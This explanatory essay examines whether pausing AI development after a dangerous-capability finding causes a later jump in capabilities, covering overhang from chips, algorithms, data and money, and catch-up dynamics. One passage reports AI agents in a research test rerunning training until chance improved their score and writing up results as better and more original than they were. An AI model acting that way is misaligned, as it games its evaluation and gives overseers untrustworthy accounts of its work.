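# Whether pausing AI development after a dangerous-capability finding leads to a faster rise in capabilities later

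## The argument that a pause leads to a jump

A pause in AI development is a halt to raising the capabilities of the strongest models, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Existing models may stay in use. The usual reason for a pause is safety. For example, a developer that finds its newest model can break into well-defended computer systems may want time to build protections before making a stronger one. An old objection is that capabilities can rise faster after a pause than they would have without one. During the pause, chips keep getting faster and more plentiful, and researchers keep finding better methods. Developers can then put all of these improvements to use at once when the pause ends.

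Overhang is the gap between the capabilities developers have and those they could quickly reach if they were allowed to and chose to. Catch-up is growth that is faster after a pause than before it and brings capabilities some or all of the way back to where they would have been without the pause. Suppose capability rises by one unit a month and developers stop for six months. If they then regain all the lost ground within two months, capability rises by eight units in those two months, four times the old speed. It ends up no higher than it would have been without the pause, so the objection is to the faster rise, not to a higher level. If developers instead resume at one unit a month, they stay six months behind and there is no jump.

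### How compute and algorithms produce capability

Developers make a model by training it in stages. In pretraining, thousands of chips pass a large body of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts that text well. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Compute means both the chips and the calculations they do. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

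The final training run, which produces the released model, uses only a small share of a developer's compute. Researchers first try out methods in many smaller experimental runs, and the developer later needs compute for inference, which is running the finished model for customers and staff. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI's 2024 spending included $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Final runs are a small part even of the research and development total. Epoch AI estimated their share at the Chinese developer MiniMax at about 12% (plausibly 6% to 24%), excluding a family of video models, and found a similar share at OpenAI. A rule that stopped only final runs would therefore leave roughly nine tenths of a developer's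 research and development compute free for experiments.

Those experiments produce algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so doubling both makes it four times as large. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, was stronger than GPT-4.5, but its final training run used less compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Counting experiments, GPT-5 likely took more compute to develop, at a time when OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion toward about $9 billion.

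### Dangerous-capability findings

Developers test their models for capabilities that could do great harm, both during training and before release. A dangerous-capability finding is a test result that shows, or fails to rule out, that a model has reached a level its developer or a regulator has defined as dangerous. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's notice about a model named Astra, reported only that the company could not rule this out.

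Company safety frameworks set out what should happen after a dangerous-capability finding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It addresses harms of at least thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. At High, OpenAI's main duties are to secure the model against theft and to put safeguards against misuse in place before release. At Critical, the model is dangerous even during development, and OpenAI undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet the Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems and write working attacks on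 them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only the goal.

One test of the Critical threshold for AI research is whether a model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps that up for several months. A developer that paused because a model met this test would resume work with a tool for turning the chips and ideas it had accumulated into better models unusually fast.

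As written, the halt clause lets OpenAI resume development once it has *specified* the safeguards. A separate provision requires the company to keep risk during development sufficiently low, but neither limits how fast development may go after a halt. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objected that the sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Other rules produce smaller pauses. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that requires added safeguards as models reach set thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now also requires a safety review before a model can move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release.

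### What stops, who stops, and how it ends

"Pause" covers very different proposals. The narrowest would stop only the largest training runs, usually by capping compute. One example is an international agreement proposed by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require developers to declare runs above 10²² (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*). By common estimates, training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twenty times the 10²⁴ limit, so the cap is low, though better algorithms let developers do more under it.

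A wider pause stops all research aimed at capabilities, including small experiments, so somebody has to decide which research counts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes how to draw that line and how auditors could check it. The paper is about pacing, which means slowing the rise in capabilities without stopping it. In its worked example, a company devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities research when unrestrained and 20% when it slows down, with 51% then going to customers. An even wider pause could also halt the production of AI chips.

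The number of developers that pause matters as much. OpenAI acted alone in 2026 when it stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, as it described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also acted alone that November when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants companies and eventually governments to slow down together, but he does not want a general halt. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible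 and undesirable".

A pause may end on a set date or when developers meet a condition. Governments may also relax it in steps, for instance by raising a cap on compute a little each year. Or it may collapse because a new government repeals it or developers find a way around it. Anthropic's delay has both an end date and a condition, since the company will extend it if safety progress by January falls short.

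### What builds up in the meantime

An overhang can form without a pause. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) traces the AI boom to an overhang. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, factories already made close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and vast amounts of digital text already existed. Once language models gave companies a reason to want the chips and text, companies could get both very quickly.

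Four kinds of overhang can grow during a pause, and chips are the easiest to measure. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, capacity grows by about 80% in six months and elevenfold in two years. The stock of chips can grow during a pause, but computing time lost while chips sit idle can't be recovered. When work resumes, a developer could also use chips it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that leading developers together probably use under half of the world's AI compute.

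Algorithms build up as ideas that have worked in small experiments but haven't yet been tried in a large training run. Data build up as new text, records of how people use existing models, and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Unspent money can also build up. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A developer that stops training but keeps its customers still has income, and could later make several years' worth of spending increases at once. Money is probably the least dependable of the four stores, since investors who paid for growth may leave if a pause drags on.

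Which of these grow depends on what the pause stops.

| What stops | Chips | Algorithms | Data | Money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The largest training runs | Build up | Build up, with tests only at small scale | Build up | Builds up while existing models earn |
| All capability research | Build up | Only what outsiders publish or safety work turns up | Mostly build up | Builds up while existing models earn |
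| The largest runs and chip production | Existing stock only | Build up, with tests only at small scale | Build up | Builds up, with few new chips to buy |

OpenAI's framework does not specify how much "further development" covers. In August 2026, the company kept its largest planned run on hold but continued smaller-scale training, so that pause belongs near the top row.

Gains in chips and algorithms multiply. If the stock of chips grows by a factor *c* each year and the efficiency of algorithms by a factor *a*, then a pause of *T* years raises the effective compute available to developers by a factor of (*c* × *a*)^*T*. If *c* is 3.3 and, purely for illustration, *a* is 2, a six-month pause gives a factor of about 2.6 and a two-year pause a factor of about 44. These figures are closer to an upper bound than a forecast, because they assume that the pause slows neither rate and that developers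 can get their usual share of the new chips.

### From an open letter to an objection

The best-known proposal for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. It called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter specified that the pause would not cover AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that systems already on the market could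 stay there.

A pause of this design lets all four kinds of overhang grow. It stops the largest training runs for at least a set period. Governments would track large pools of compute, but the design doesn't call for limits on chip production. It even encourages developers to keep making their current systems more accurate, which is hard to separate from algorithmic progress.

That autumn, a group of forecasters, campaigners and researchers debated pauses in a series of online essays. Nearly all of them thought AI was dangerous, but none defended the plain six-month pause. Many expected that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big run anyway, so the pause would stop nothing. If it did stop anything, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and when it ended every company would rush to make half a year of progress in one jump.

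One opponent of pauses said that the chip performance a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years, which compounds to sixteenfold over a decade. At that rate, it would rise only about 15% during a six-month pause, too little to cause much of a jump. Total computing capacity has grown much faster since 2022 because buyers have also been paying for many more chips. The worry about short pauses therefore has more to do with chip production and spending than with better chips.

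Some people who still favored a pause suggested starting it just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have the most capable models to study, and limiting it to the time rivals would need to catch up to where the leading developers had stopped. But it was hard to know when that moment had come. A dangerous-capability finding is an attempt to identify it, which is partly why the old objection to pausing matters again. Others wanted a pause to last until governments had built a regulator, or indefinitely.

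A direct reply to the objection is that an overhang does harm only if somebody gets to use it, so a limit that holds or loosens slowly need not cause a jump. A paused team would also probably handle a very large training run less well than a team that had done one a tenth of the size the year before.

### The five premises

Applied to a pause that follows a dangerous-capability finding, the objection comes down to five claims.

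1. Inputs keep improving during the pause. Chip factories do not depend on any one training run, so this looks safest for chips. It is less clear for algorithms, if some methods show their worth only at large scale, and for money, if investors pay for the promise of new models.

2. Developers can apply the stored gains quickly afterwards. The doubt here is whether a developer can skip steps. If each generation of models depends on lessons from the one before, or if large runs take months to prepare regardless of how many chips are waiting, much of the overhang stays out of reach for a while.

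3. The limits end suddenly, or developers evade them. A fixed date invites a rush on the day after it. A cap that rises in steps does not, provided that governments keep to the schedule and developers keep to the cap.

4. A fast rise is more dangerous than the same rise spread out. The case for this is that people find and fix faults by working with models only slightly stronger than the last ones, and a jump gives them less time at each level. Against it, a slower rise also means more months with dangerous models in use.

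5. Safety work done in the pause does not make up for the added danger. Researchers who have a dangerous model in hand and time to study it might learn enough to make even a steep rise safer than a gradual one would have been. Or they might learn little, if the problems that matter show up only in stronger models.

The argument's premises can each be partly true. Suppose that a pause halves the growth of inputs, and that developers can quickly use half of what they have stored. A six-month pause would then lead to a modest jump, equal to about six weeks of ordinary progress. A four-year pause would lead to a jump equal to a year of progress.

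The premises also concern two different questions. How fast capabilities rise after a pause depends on whether inputs grow, whether developers can use them quickly, and how the limits end. Whether the pause was a mistake also depends on how much safety improves, both during the pause and during the rise that follows. A pause that causes no jump could still waste everyone's time, and one that causes a steep jump could still leave people safer if the time went into learning to control the model that prompted it.

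Amodei's view of the 2023 letter was based almost entirely on safety rather than speed. He argues that a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. In his view, the models were too weak to deceive anyone or attack a network, so researchers could have learned little from them about AI that can. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on making AI behave as intended.

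## Algorithmic progress while large training runs are stopped

If a pause stops only the largest training runs, developers can continue smaller experiments and could even use the compute set aside for the large runs to do more of them. Algorithms would therefore keep improving. How much this adds to an overhang depends on how fast algorithms normally improve and how many improvements need a large run to be discovered or to be useful.

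### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gave an early estimate for image classification. It found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. The paper cautioned that this figure might greatly understate overall progress, because it left out the work that made new capabilities possible.

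For language models, the most cited estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. On this estimate, it halved about every eight months and fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from fitting an equation to hundreds of models, relating how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of text it learned from and its date. But with updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

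Several revisions since then are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many different tests onto one scale, has a main estimate of about sixfold a year. Its simpler method of comparing individual models gave a median of about tenfold, but with results from twofold to 400-fold, and the paper calls that method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found a median of 16-fold, and reached the 60-fold of its title by giving some capability levels more weight than others. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

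Other estimates have stayed near the old figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) studied the cost of running models rather than training them. It measured how fast prices fell for open models, which anybody with enough chips can offer to customers, and removed the part of the fall due to cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which also cites a 2025 guess by Amodei of about fourfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of tenfold across all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and 50-fold.

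The estimates vary this much because there is little data. One way to make them is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through those models. Few models qualify, so a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement over a year would be 240-million-fold. The other way is to fit a statistical model to all the data, as the 2024 paper did, but the result then depends on the model's assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

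Much of the algorithmic progress measured in these studies probably comes from better data. In distillation, for example, a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. This counts as a very large gain in efficiency, but a developer can't surpass its best model by distilling it. Some of the measured progress would therefore help weaker developers catch up during a pause without raising the capabilities that leading developers could quickly reach afterwards.

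### A one-year pause in numbers

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute normally grows about tenfold a year. It multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for more spending on it and 3 for better algorithms, then rounds the product, 11.25, down to 10. Suppose, in similar round numbers, that compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. After a year's pause, the first large training run could then use up to 12 times as much effective compute as one before the pause. If only algorithms advanced during the pause, it could use three times as much.

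Algorithms may also advance more slowly than usual. If they advance at half their usual logarithmic rate, a threefold gain takes two years instead of one, and one year gives a gain of about 1.7-fold (the square root of three). The table adds a second column for Epoch AI's tenfold guess.

| What grows during a one-year pause | Stored gain if algorithms normally improve threefold a year | Stored gain if they normally improve tenfold a year |
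| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute and algorithms, both at their usual rates | 12 | 40 |
| Compute at its usual rate, algorithms at half theirs | 6.9 | 12.6 |
| Algorithms only, at their usual rate | 3 | 10 |
| Algorithms only, at half their usual rate | 1.7 | 3.2 |

These numbers are easier to judge as months of ordinary progress. When effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, developers would make a threefold gain in a little over five months and a 1.7-fold gain in under three. If algorithms improve at the tenfold rate, they alone add about seven and a half months of progress over a year's pause, or half that if they slow to half speed. So unless compute also builds up, a year's pause leaves developers well short of where they would have been, even if they can use every method developed during the pause on the first day after it ends.

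### How much compute past inventions took

The half-speed rows are only a guess about how a pause would affect research. Looking at how much compute researchers needed to find existing methods could improve that guess. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pretraining innovations, all used in either the predecessors or the final versions of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

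For each innovation, Barnett added up the calculations used to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, and the two measures can differ greatly. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, took a negligible number of calculations but required hardware about as fast as 50 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible calculation. Many of these produce a mathematically identical result more efficiently, so they can be checked without training a whole model.

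Barnett then worked out how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a cap on compute.

- If the cap on total calculations had been the amount used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, about half of the innovations would have survived.
- If the cap on hardware had been eight H100s, which fit in a single server, about half would have survived as well.

Both caps are far tighter than a halt to the largest training runs. Barnett, who works at MIRI, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The result is inconvenient for MIRI, whose draft treaty restricts algorithm research as well as training runs for this reason.

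Among algorithmic inventions that took a meaningful amount of compute, though, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continues, the median will be 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, which is also the draft treaty's ceiling for a training run. Many such projects would still be allowed, because Barnett's totals cover all of a paper's experiments and the treaty's ceiling applies to each run separately. A pause on only the largest runs would easily allow them, since the largest runs in 2025 already used 10 to 100 times as much compute.

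The study probably understates how much compute research takes. It counts the experiments in published papers but leaves out failed ideas, unpublished trials and later work to check that a method holds up in larger models. It also leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything in the later stages of training. But researchers under a compute cap could have run smaller experiments than they did. Barnett's count also gives all 36 innovations the same weight, which is a more basic problem. If a few of them produced most of the gains, the effect of a cap depends heavily on whether those few are in the half that could still have been developed under it.

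### Gains that grow with the size of the run

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the gains to a few methods. They tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold improvement by measuring the contribution of each method. First they took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, changed one component at a time back to an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than twofold. Together, and including the switch to the Transformer itself, they reduced it 7.9-fold in small models, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

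The team then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

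The other large gain came from correcting how developers split compute between a bigger model and more text. The 2020 rule, Kaplan scaling, called for too little text, partly because it was based on small models. Replacing it with the 2022 rule, Chinchilla scaling, gave a 3.7-fold gain at the same 2023 compute. The other changes that Gundlach and colleagues included gave a combined 2.6-fold gain. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two largest changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

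If this is right, small improvements add very little. A 2.6-fold gain over eleven years is about 9% a year. Adding the literature's rough estimates for better data and better ways of splitting text into units raises this to about 26% a year. A year of small experiments that found no new method as important as the Transformer would therefore accumulate far less than a threefold gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

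That doesn't make a jump after a pause much smaller if chips have been building up in the meantime. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula for an extreme version of scale dependence. Capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either the quality of the algorithms *A* or *T* itself, whichever is smaller:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

Suppose *A* and *T* both start at 100, so that capability is 10,000. During a year's pause, researchers raise *A* to 300, but no run may use more than 100 units of compute. Capability stays at 10,000, and the new algorithms seem worthless. If developers then resume with 400 units of compute, capability rises to 300 × 400, or 120,000, which is the full twelvefold jump from the example above. If they resume with the same 100 units, they gain nothing, whereas the ordinary calculation would give a threefold gain. With scale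 dependence, the value of the stored algorithms therefore depends heavily on how much compute is available when training resumes. A pause that also limited chips would hold back both compute and the gains from those algorithms.

The evidence for strong scale dependence is still limited. The 2024 paper behind the threefold figure reports that scale-dependent changes were negligible in its historical data. The largest Transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters, and their main result extrapolates a trend across about five orders of magnitude of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls their finding conclusive, which is too strong for an extrapolation that long. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explain this more easily than scale-dependent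 methods do. Better data also more easily explain GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5. GPT-5's final training run was smaller while spending on experiments rose, which is close to a test of the narrowest kind of pause.

### What small experiments can find

A method that is valuable at large scale may still take little compute to invent. By Barnett's count, the experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which would fit under both of his caps. The Transformer already had a large advantage at the compute levels of 2017, so its inventors could see that it was useful, but most of its later value came from other people building bigger versions. A discovery like this during a pause would make possible a large gain in capability that would go unused until large training runs resumed, and its discoverers would probably underestimate that gain.

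Kaplan scaling is an example of small experiments leading to a wrong conclusion. A developer that had to stop at that point would have resumed with a plan to make its next model too large for the amount of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that one test is enough for a method that saves the same proportion of compute at every size, but researchers need tests at many sizes if the saving could be twofold in a small run and a thousandfold in a very large one. They don't know in advance which kind of method they have. Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many methods that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. A University of Chicago team's review of past advances, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate.

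This is hard to reconcile with Barnett's figure for the Transformer unless most of the compute was used for validation. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a pause hinders testing new methods much more than inventing them. Developers would end the pause with a long list of candidate methods and would need some of their first months back to find out which ones work.

Research on the later stages of training would slow less. Training a model to reason through a problem before answering would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but developers now have large models to try such ideas on, and they would keep those models during a pause on new pretraining runs. OpenAI's two-week halt did stop some of this work because it covered reinforcement learning.

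### Whether a shortage of compute makes research more efficient

Some people expect a cap on compute to speed up algorithmic progress, because researchers who can't increase capability with bigger runs will look harder for efficiency. Barnett thinks this is plausible. Researchers would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas sooner and turn towards methods that need little compute to develop and work well in small models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs in the past because they were preparing for large runs. With runs capped, they might find more methods that suit small ones.

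There are good reasons to doubt that a cap on large training runs would speed up algorithmic progress overall. Developers already have a strong motive to save compute, since it is one of their largest costs and a method that halves the compute needed for a model lets them train a better one with the same chips. A cap may move staff from planning large runs to looking for better methods, but if it also covers experiments, it restricts the work those staff need to do. The case for a speed-up is therefore strongest when the cap applies only to final runs and experiments are unrestricted. Even then, the extra effort might go into methods that suit small models, which would do more to weaken the cap than to speed up the next large run.

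DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer that has done well with few chips, because the United States restricts exports of the best chips to China. It came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Epoch AI finds this unsurprising if algorithms improve several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation. In Barnett's list, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, though he warns that companies tend to cite their own work. So a developer short of chips can invent useful methods and borrow many more from others. Nobody knows how many DeepSeek would have invented with plenty of chips, so its example can't show whether the shortage led it to invent more.

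There is also some evidence against the idea that limiting researchers to small training runs speeds up algorithmic progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers with little compute have gained much less from new algorithms than those with a lot. For runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, they think algorithmic progress over a decade may have been only 20-fold, less than their 32-fold estimate for hardware. Many researchers worked at small scales throughout that period, often because they had no choice, and efficiency at those scales did not rise sharply.

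### Existing models as researchers

Existing models could keep helping with research while the training of their successors is paused. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI agents can invent a new training method on their own. They gave two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each had to beat a strong existing method for the later stages of training. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that technique.

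Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better and more original than they were. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the human method, but neither fully solved the task, so models evidently still had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

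This is only one task, and it is hard. The human technique succeeded and was published, unlike most human attempts to invent a training method. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar result from another test. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions but lacked creativity and judgment, and the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both papers.

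Models are much more useful when people direct them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives figures on the company's own research, based on internal records. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

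AI can lead work without speeding up progress, but there is some evidence that it does speed it up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The benchmarks also favor tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the real improvement.

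Still, a speed-up of this size would make the threefold figure badly out of date. Suppose that benchmark scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and that effective compute used to grow twelvefold a year, with chips contributing a factor of four and algorithms and data a factor of three. Doubling the speed of progress would raise that growth to 144-fold a year. If chips still contribute only a factor of four, algorithms and data must contribute a factor of 36. METR's overall range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, would put the contribution of algorithms and data between about 6-fold and more than 400-fold a year. The upper end is hard to believe, and the conversion is rough, but even the lower end is twice the usual figure.

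A pause would remove some of this speed. METR found that AI's contribution grew over time as Anthropic's staff got access to stronger models. Without new ones, the contribution would stay near its present level, apart from what developers could add with better tools and more agents. It could fall if a safety review like OpenAI's kept the developer's own staff from using the model with the dangerous capability, since that model is likely to be the most useful one for their research and they would have to go back to its weaker predecessor. If staff could use the new model to look for better algorithms while large runs were on hold, the overhang could grow faster than any of the historical rates.

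## How fast capabilities rise after work resumes

Chips and methods that build up during a pause raise capabilities only once developers use them. The AI Impacts essay *Cruxes for overhang* describes two limiting models of how quickly this could happen. In the full catch-up model, after a pause, a developer soon returns to the path it would have followed without one. In the restart model, it continues at the old rate from where it stopped.

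Suppose a developer is 18 months away from some level of capability when it pauses for a year. If it catches up fully, it reaches that level six months after resuming, the same date as without the pause. If it continues from where it stopped at its earlier pace, it needs the full 18 months after resuming. If the level was only three months away, the original date passes during the pause, so a developer that catches up fully reaches the level as soon as it resumes, while one that continues at its earlier pace needs another three months.

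AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between these models but doesn't know where. It suggests asking how good a model trained in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4 would have been. OpenAI trained GPT-4 four years later, so if algorithms improve threefold a year, the 2018 model would have had about an eightieth of GPT-4's effective compute. More chips alone would have brought developers only part of the way to GPT-4. After a pause, developers would also have newer methods, though they wouldn't have tested them at full scale.

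### Steps that developers may not be able to skip

Developers learn to do very large training runs partly by doing smaller ones, though AI Impacts can't say how much one run improves the next. In the worst case, developers would gain almost nothing from the extra money spent on a run far larger than any previous one, so they would have to scale up gradually no matter how many chips they had.

Intermediate models also supply things that later models need. Staff use them to write code and run experiments, customers pay for them, and their use provides training data. Visible progress attracts investors and keeps researchers from leaving. A developer that skips a generation of models misses all of this, so AI Impacts considers full catch-up less realistic than it first seems. It also mentions that intermediate models can slow progress if their capabilities frighten companies or governments into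 holding back, as in a pause after a dangerous-capability finding.

Companies that trail the leaders often catch up quickly, partly because they have somebody to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Chinese developers can, for example, train on the outputs of American models and adopt methods that have already worked at scale. If all the leading developers paused together, the first to resume would have no such help. The speed with which DeepSeek approached the performance of OpenAI's o1 is therefore weak evidence of how fast a leading developer could make up the progress it missed during a pause.

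Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimated that training a leading model takes about three months. It then used simple spreadsheet models to study how retraining would affect a period in which AI does all AI research and each improvement speeds up the next. In these models, the efficiency of algorithms initially doubled about every month. If developers could apply each improvement at once, capabilities grew without limit after about five months. If they had to keep retraining, reaching that point took about 16 months when the first training run lasted 100 days, and ten months when it lasted 30 days.

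The length of a training run isn't fixed, though. Developers can use efficiency gains, or chips that build up during a pause, to train an equally good model faster instead of a better model in the same time. With four times as many chips, a three-month run would take about three weeks if developers could spread the work across all of them. Forethought also points out that some improvements, such as better tools and cheaper inference, don't require a new model. So training time probably limits how fast capabilities rise in the first few months after a pause, but less than it would if developers resumed with the same chips as before.

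### Whether chips, money and staff keep coming

*Against "argument from overhang risk"* (August 2023) argues that a pause reduces demand for nearly everything that goes into better models. Chipmakers would invest less in new designs and factories, developers would spend less on research, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs also depend on one another in sequence. Working through an overhang could therefore take nearly as long as the same progress would have taken without a pause. According to the essay, a sharp jump would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others grew as usual.

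Commenters replied that a realistic pause would be close to that exception. It would probably cap only the largest training runs, so researchers would keep improving methods and companies would keep buying chips to run existing models. One commenter thought this would leave about 90% of the overhang problem. Others added that existing chip projects would continue for years, and that people would keep entering the field unless they expected a long pause.

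One of them also estimated the jump after three years at about 32,000-fold, by multiplying a 64-fold improvement in the chips a dollar buys, a 64-fold improvement in algorithms and an eightfold rise in spending. The figure for chips is much too high, because it assumes three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last. If computing capacity instead grows 3.3-fold a year, including the effect of higher spending, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the total after three years is about 970-fold. That would still be an enormous jump, but it assumes that a pause leaves both rates unchanged.

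According to the essay, they probably wouldn't stay unchanged, especially in a long pause. Chipmakers plan for the demand they expect, and the essay argues that developers would be unlikely to keep raising their budgets for ten years if they couldn't train larger models. This is a good objection to extrapolating over a decade. For a pause of a few months, the commenters' argument is stronger, since chip companies can't change their plans that fast and customers would keep using existing models.

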